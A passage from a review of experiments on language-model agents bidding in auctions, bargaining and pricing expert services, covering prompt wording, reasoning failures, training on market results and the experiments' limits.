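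The evidence for these effects is fairly weak. The effects of both helpful hints are statistically significant by the usual test, but they narrowly miss significance after a correction for testing 20 changes. The results also come from only four models and may not hold for others.

Changing the auction format also helped. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises in small steps, and at each step every bidder chooses to stay or leave. The last remaining bidder pays the price at which the previous one dropped out. The best plan is again based on one's true value: leave when the price reaches it. GPT-4o underbid by an average of $3.30 with sealed bids and $0.50 with the clock, and Gemma's average underbid fell from $5.30 to $0.30. Claude bidders who didn't mention the right rule in their plans left almost as close to their value as those who did, so the format itself seems to have helped.

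Shah and colleagues kept the auction sealed-bid but described the bids as exit prices on an imaginary clock. The new description cut GPT-4o's error from 11.8% to 6.2% but raised Gemini's from 5.0% to 9.3%. Claude's average error fell slightly, but the share of its bids within 2% of its value dropped from 28% to 7%.

### Newer models

More capable models mostly bid as theory predicts in the basic second-price auction. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose bids differed from their values by an average of 3 cents. Many of the models' plans included a formal argument for bidding one's value. The older models' errors therefore look like reasoning failures that better models can overcome.

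However, another wording of the same rule caused large errors. In this version, a bidder's "price to win" was the highest bid by anyone else, and a bidder who beat that price would win and pay it. Claude Sonnet 5 had been bidding its exact value, but with this wording it missed by $8.70 on average. It often correctly derived the equilibrium for a first-price auction and bid two thirds of its value. Gemini's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models still bid correctly.

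Claude Sonnet 5 evidently knew some auction theory but applied the wrong part of it. This also calls for caution about the models that bid perfectly, since they could have recognised a textbook problem. GPT-5.1 might likewise do well in a standard auction but misprice expert services, which are less familiar.

GPT-5-mini's results suggest a more specific weakness. It bid almost perfectly when each bidder knew her own value, but made substantial errors when the item was worth the same to everybody and each bidder had only a rough estimate of that value. The item was worth between $20 and $29, and each estimate could be up to $20 too high or too low, so the highest of three such estimates is $10 too high on average. The bidder with the highest estimate usually wins, so she should bid as if her estimate were too optimistic. Bidders who forget this overpay, which economists call the winner's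 curse.

Like a bidder in the shared-value auction, a seller of expert services has to draw inferences from what others know or believe, because he must work out what buyers will conclude from his prices. The comparison is only suggestive, since GPT-5-mini made just 30 bids in each version of the auction.

An experimenter could test GPT-5.1 more directly by telling its selfish sellers that buyers expect to be cheated. If the sellers then posted a big price of 3 when no rule applied, they had probably misjudged what buyers believed in the original experiment. If they still charged 7, they either couldn't do the rest of the calculation or didn't act on the result.

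### Calculating correctly and choosing wrongly

An agent can also identify the best option but choose a different one. Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, looked for this in six small reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each model had to choose from a menu of five or seven bids in an auction where the winner pays their own bid. The prompt gave the item's value, each bid's chance of winning and the formula for expected profit, so the models only had to calculate and choose, without predicting other bids.

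When the models were limited to 768 tokens (roughly, word fragments) of reasoning, their wrong answers lost them between 7% and 17% of the profit a calculator would have earned. For five of the six models, arithmetic errors explained at most 5% of the gap between the model and the calculator, or 17% on a more pessimistic count. Most of the loss came from cases where the model had written down the value of the best bid but then chose a different one. In one case, Qwen3-4B had ranked the best bid first but ran out of tokens while evaluating another, and then chose the highest bid on the menu. Given more tokens, it finished the list and chose correctly.

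The wrong answers generally leaned towards the highest bid, wherever it appeared in the list. When Khaleti and colleagues let five of the models reason for up to 4,096 tokens, the models closed 91% to 100% of the gap between their answers without reasoning and the calculator's.

Some of the apparent irrationality came from the way the models were asked for an answer. The weakest model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, closed only 42% of that gap when the experimenters requested an answer before marking its reasoning as finished, and 84% when they marked it first. GPT-5.1 is much more capable than these models, but the same check would be useful for its sellers. They could list the expected payoff from each price pair before choosing one, which would show whether a bad price came from miscalculating the payoffs or from choosing badly among them.

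### Training on market results

Training can change how a model acts on a goal stated in its prompt. Karten and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 in The Crash, the simulated price war in which many sellers went bankrupt. The training ran for 27 rounds, each with 32 simulated markets that lasted 32 days. The trained sellers also had the price-holding prompt, which told them not to follow rivals' price cuts.

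| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stability score | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Market survival | 21% | 87% |
| Survival of sellers without the price-holding prompt | 0% | 68% |
| Overall score, including the used-car market | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The stability score is high when few sellers go bankrupt and prices change little. The trained model had the highest overall score of 20 models, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.60 and GPT-5.4 at 0.38. But Karten and colleagues had trained it to do well on this kind of measure, so its lead doesn't prove that it understands markets better.

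Training strengthened the sellers' goal of a steady price that keeps sellers in business, and didn't teach them the equilibrium of the one-day game. Prices settled near $2 for a good that costs $1. If all five sellers charge $2 and each buyer compares three of them, a seller that cuts its price to $1.99 triples its sales. In a repeated game, fear of retaliation could deter that cut, but the prompt told these sellers not to retaliate.

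The welfare part of the overall score measures how well the market survives, which may not be what buyers want. It doesn't measure how much they gain, so a cartel that holds a steady price could score well. Training prevented many bankruptcies, but it did so by weakening price competition.

Bergemann and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to bargain over a single item. The models first learned to imitate artificially generated negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gains from trade but reduced the number of deals. They then bargained against a fixed opponent and received rewards based on the results. This second stage raised the number of deals again but reversed part of the increase in their share.

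The first stage of training taught the models to hold out for a good price, and the second taught them to close the deal. A player following an equilibrium would balance these aims and never accept a deal that loses money. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the departure from equilibrium to the reward, which didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. After the first stage, though, the models adjusted their bargaining to the item's value, even against opponents they hadn't met in training, so they hadn't just memorised prices.

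In a third experiment, the training reward was much closer to a seller's profit. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one seller bargain with several buyers in separate conversations. The seller didn't know the buyers' budgets and had too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. Untrained models, including advanced ones, tended to concentrate on the highest bidder so far instead of checking whether another buyer could pay more. The trained seller learned to open with a high price and probe the buyers' budgets. It made substantially more profit than the untrained models, even with buyers whose budgets and bargaining styles were new to it.

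Liu and colleagues attribute the original failure to training that rewards agreeable conversation, which would give the model a goal that competes with profit. But their training both rewarded profit and gave the model practice at searching, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two the model had lacked. It also doesn't show equilibrium play, because the buyers weren't learning at the same time. A seller can do very well against particular buyers with a strategy that smarter buyers would exploit.

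### Who writes the instructions

An agent's goals can also come from the person it represents. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra let people write instructions for agents that then negotiated for them. According to Erlei and Meub's summary, people's personality traits affected the agents' behaviour through these instructions. The agents also reproduced social norms such as fair splits, and their results varied more.

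An agent that settles for less than theory predicts may be representing a cautious owner well, in which case the departure comes from the owner rather than the model. Fair splits could likewise come from the owner's instructions or from norms the model learned in training. Giving the same instructions to several models, and several people's instructions to the same model, would help separate the owner's influence from the model's.

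It also suggests that agents in a real market would vary more than those in the GPT-5.1 study, where every own-payoff seller had the same instructions. In Anthropic's Project Deal, however, instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices, so an owner's traits may not always carry over to the agent.

### Limits of the experiments

The main study of expert services tested only GPT-5.1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose different prices in the same market. For their main auction experiments, Zhu and colleagues chose models that understood the task but still made enough mistakes to study, so the average error in those experiments overstates how badly current models bid.

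GPT-5.1's correct answers to the comprehension questions don't prove that it understood the strategy, because knowing what each side earns from a choice is easier than predicting which choice the other side will make. Erlei and Meub also added hints based on those questions to the later prompts, so the agents had help they might not get in a real market.

The prompt also told each agent to "pretend like you are a participant" and not to break character. Agents may have taken this as an instruction to imitate a person in an experiment instead of finding the most profitable price. Erlei and Meub describe GPT-5.1 as fairly robust to small changes in wording, but removing the role-play would be a larger change and is worth testing.

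The agents' written reasoning can't settle which explanation is right, because it can be a poor guide to why they bid as they do. In the second-price auctions, the hint that a bid decides only whether you win improved bids in all four models, yet none of the 600 plans written after it mentioned this point. Asking agents to think about the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2% to 43%, but produced no detectable change in the average error. The plans were still a good guide to what agents would do, since bidders nearly always bid the amount they had written down.

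Many of the samples are smaller than they look. In the repeated expert-services markets, each comparison of overcharging with and without reputation uses 1,920 observations of sellers from only 30 markets. Sellers in the same market react to the same buyers and to one another, so their decisions aren't independent. Some of Shah and colleagues' clock auctions produced only two usable bids for a model, and GPT-5-mini never completed one.

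Finally, most of these agents had nothing real to gain or lose. The students in the original expert-services experiment kept their earnings, while an agent's payoff is only a number in its prompt. Real stakes might matter even though a model has no use for money of its own, since telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it was earning money for a real person changed its prices. Experiments with real shops and goods avoid this problem, but their costs, customers and instructions are harder to control, so it is harder to tell the explanations apart.
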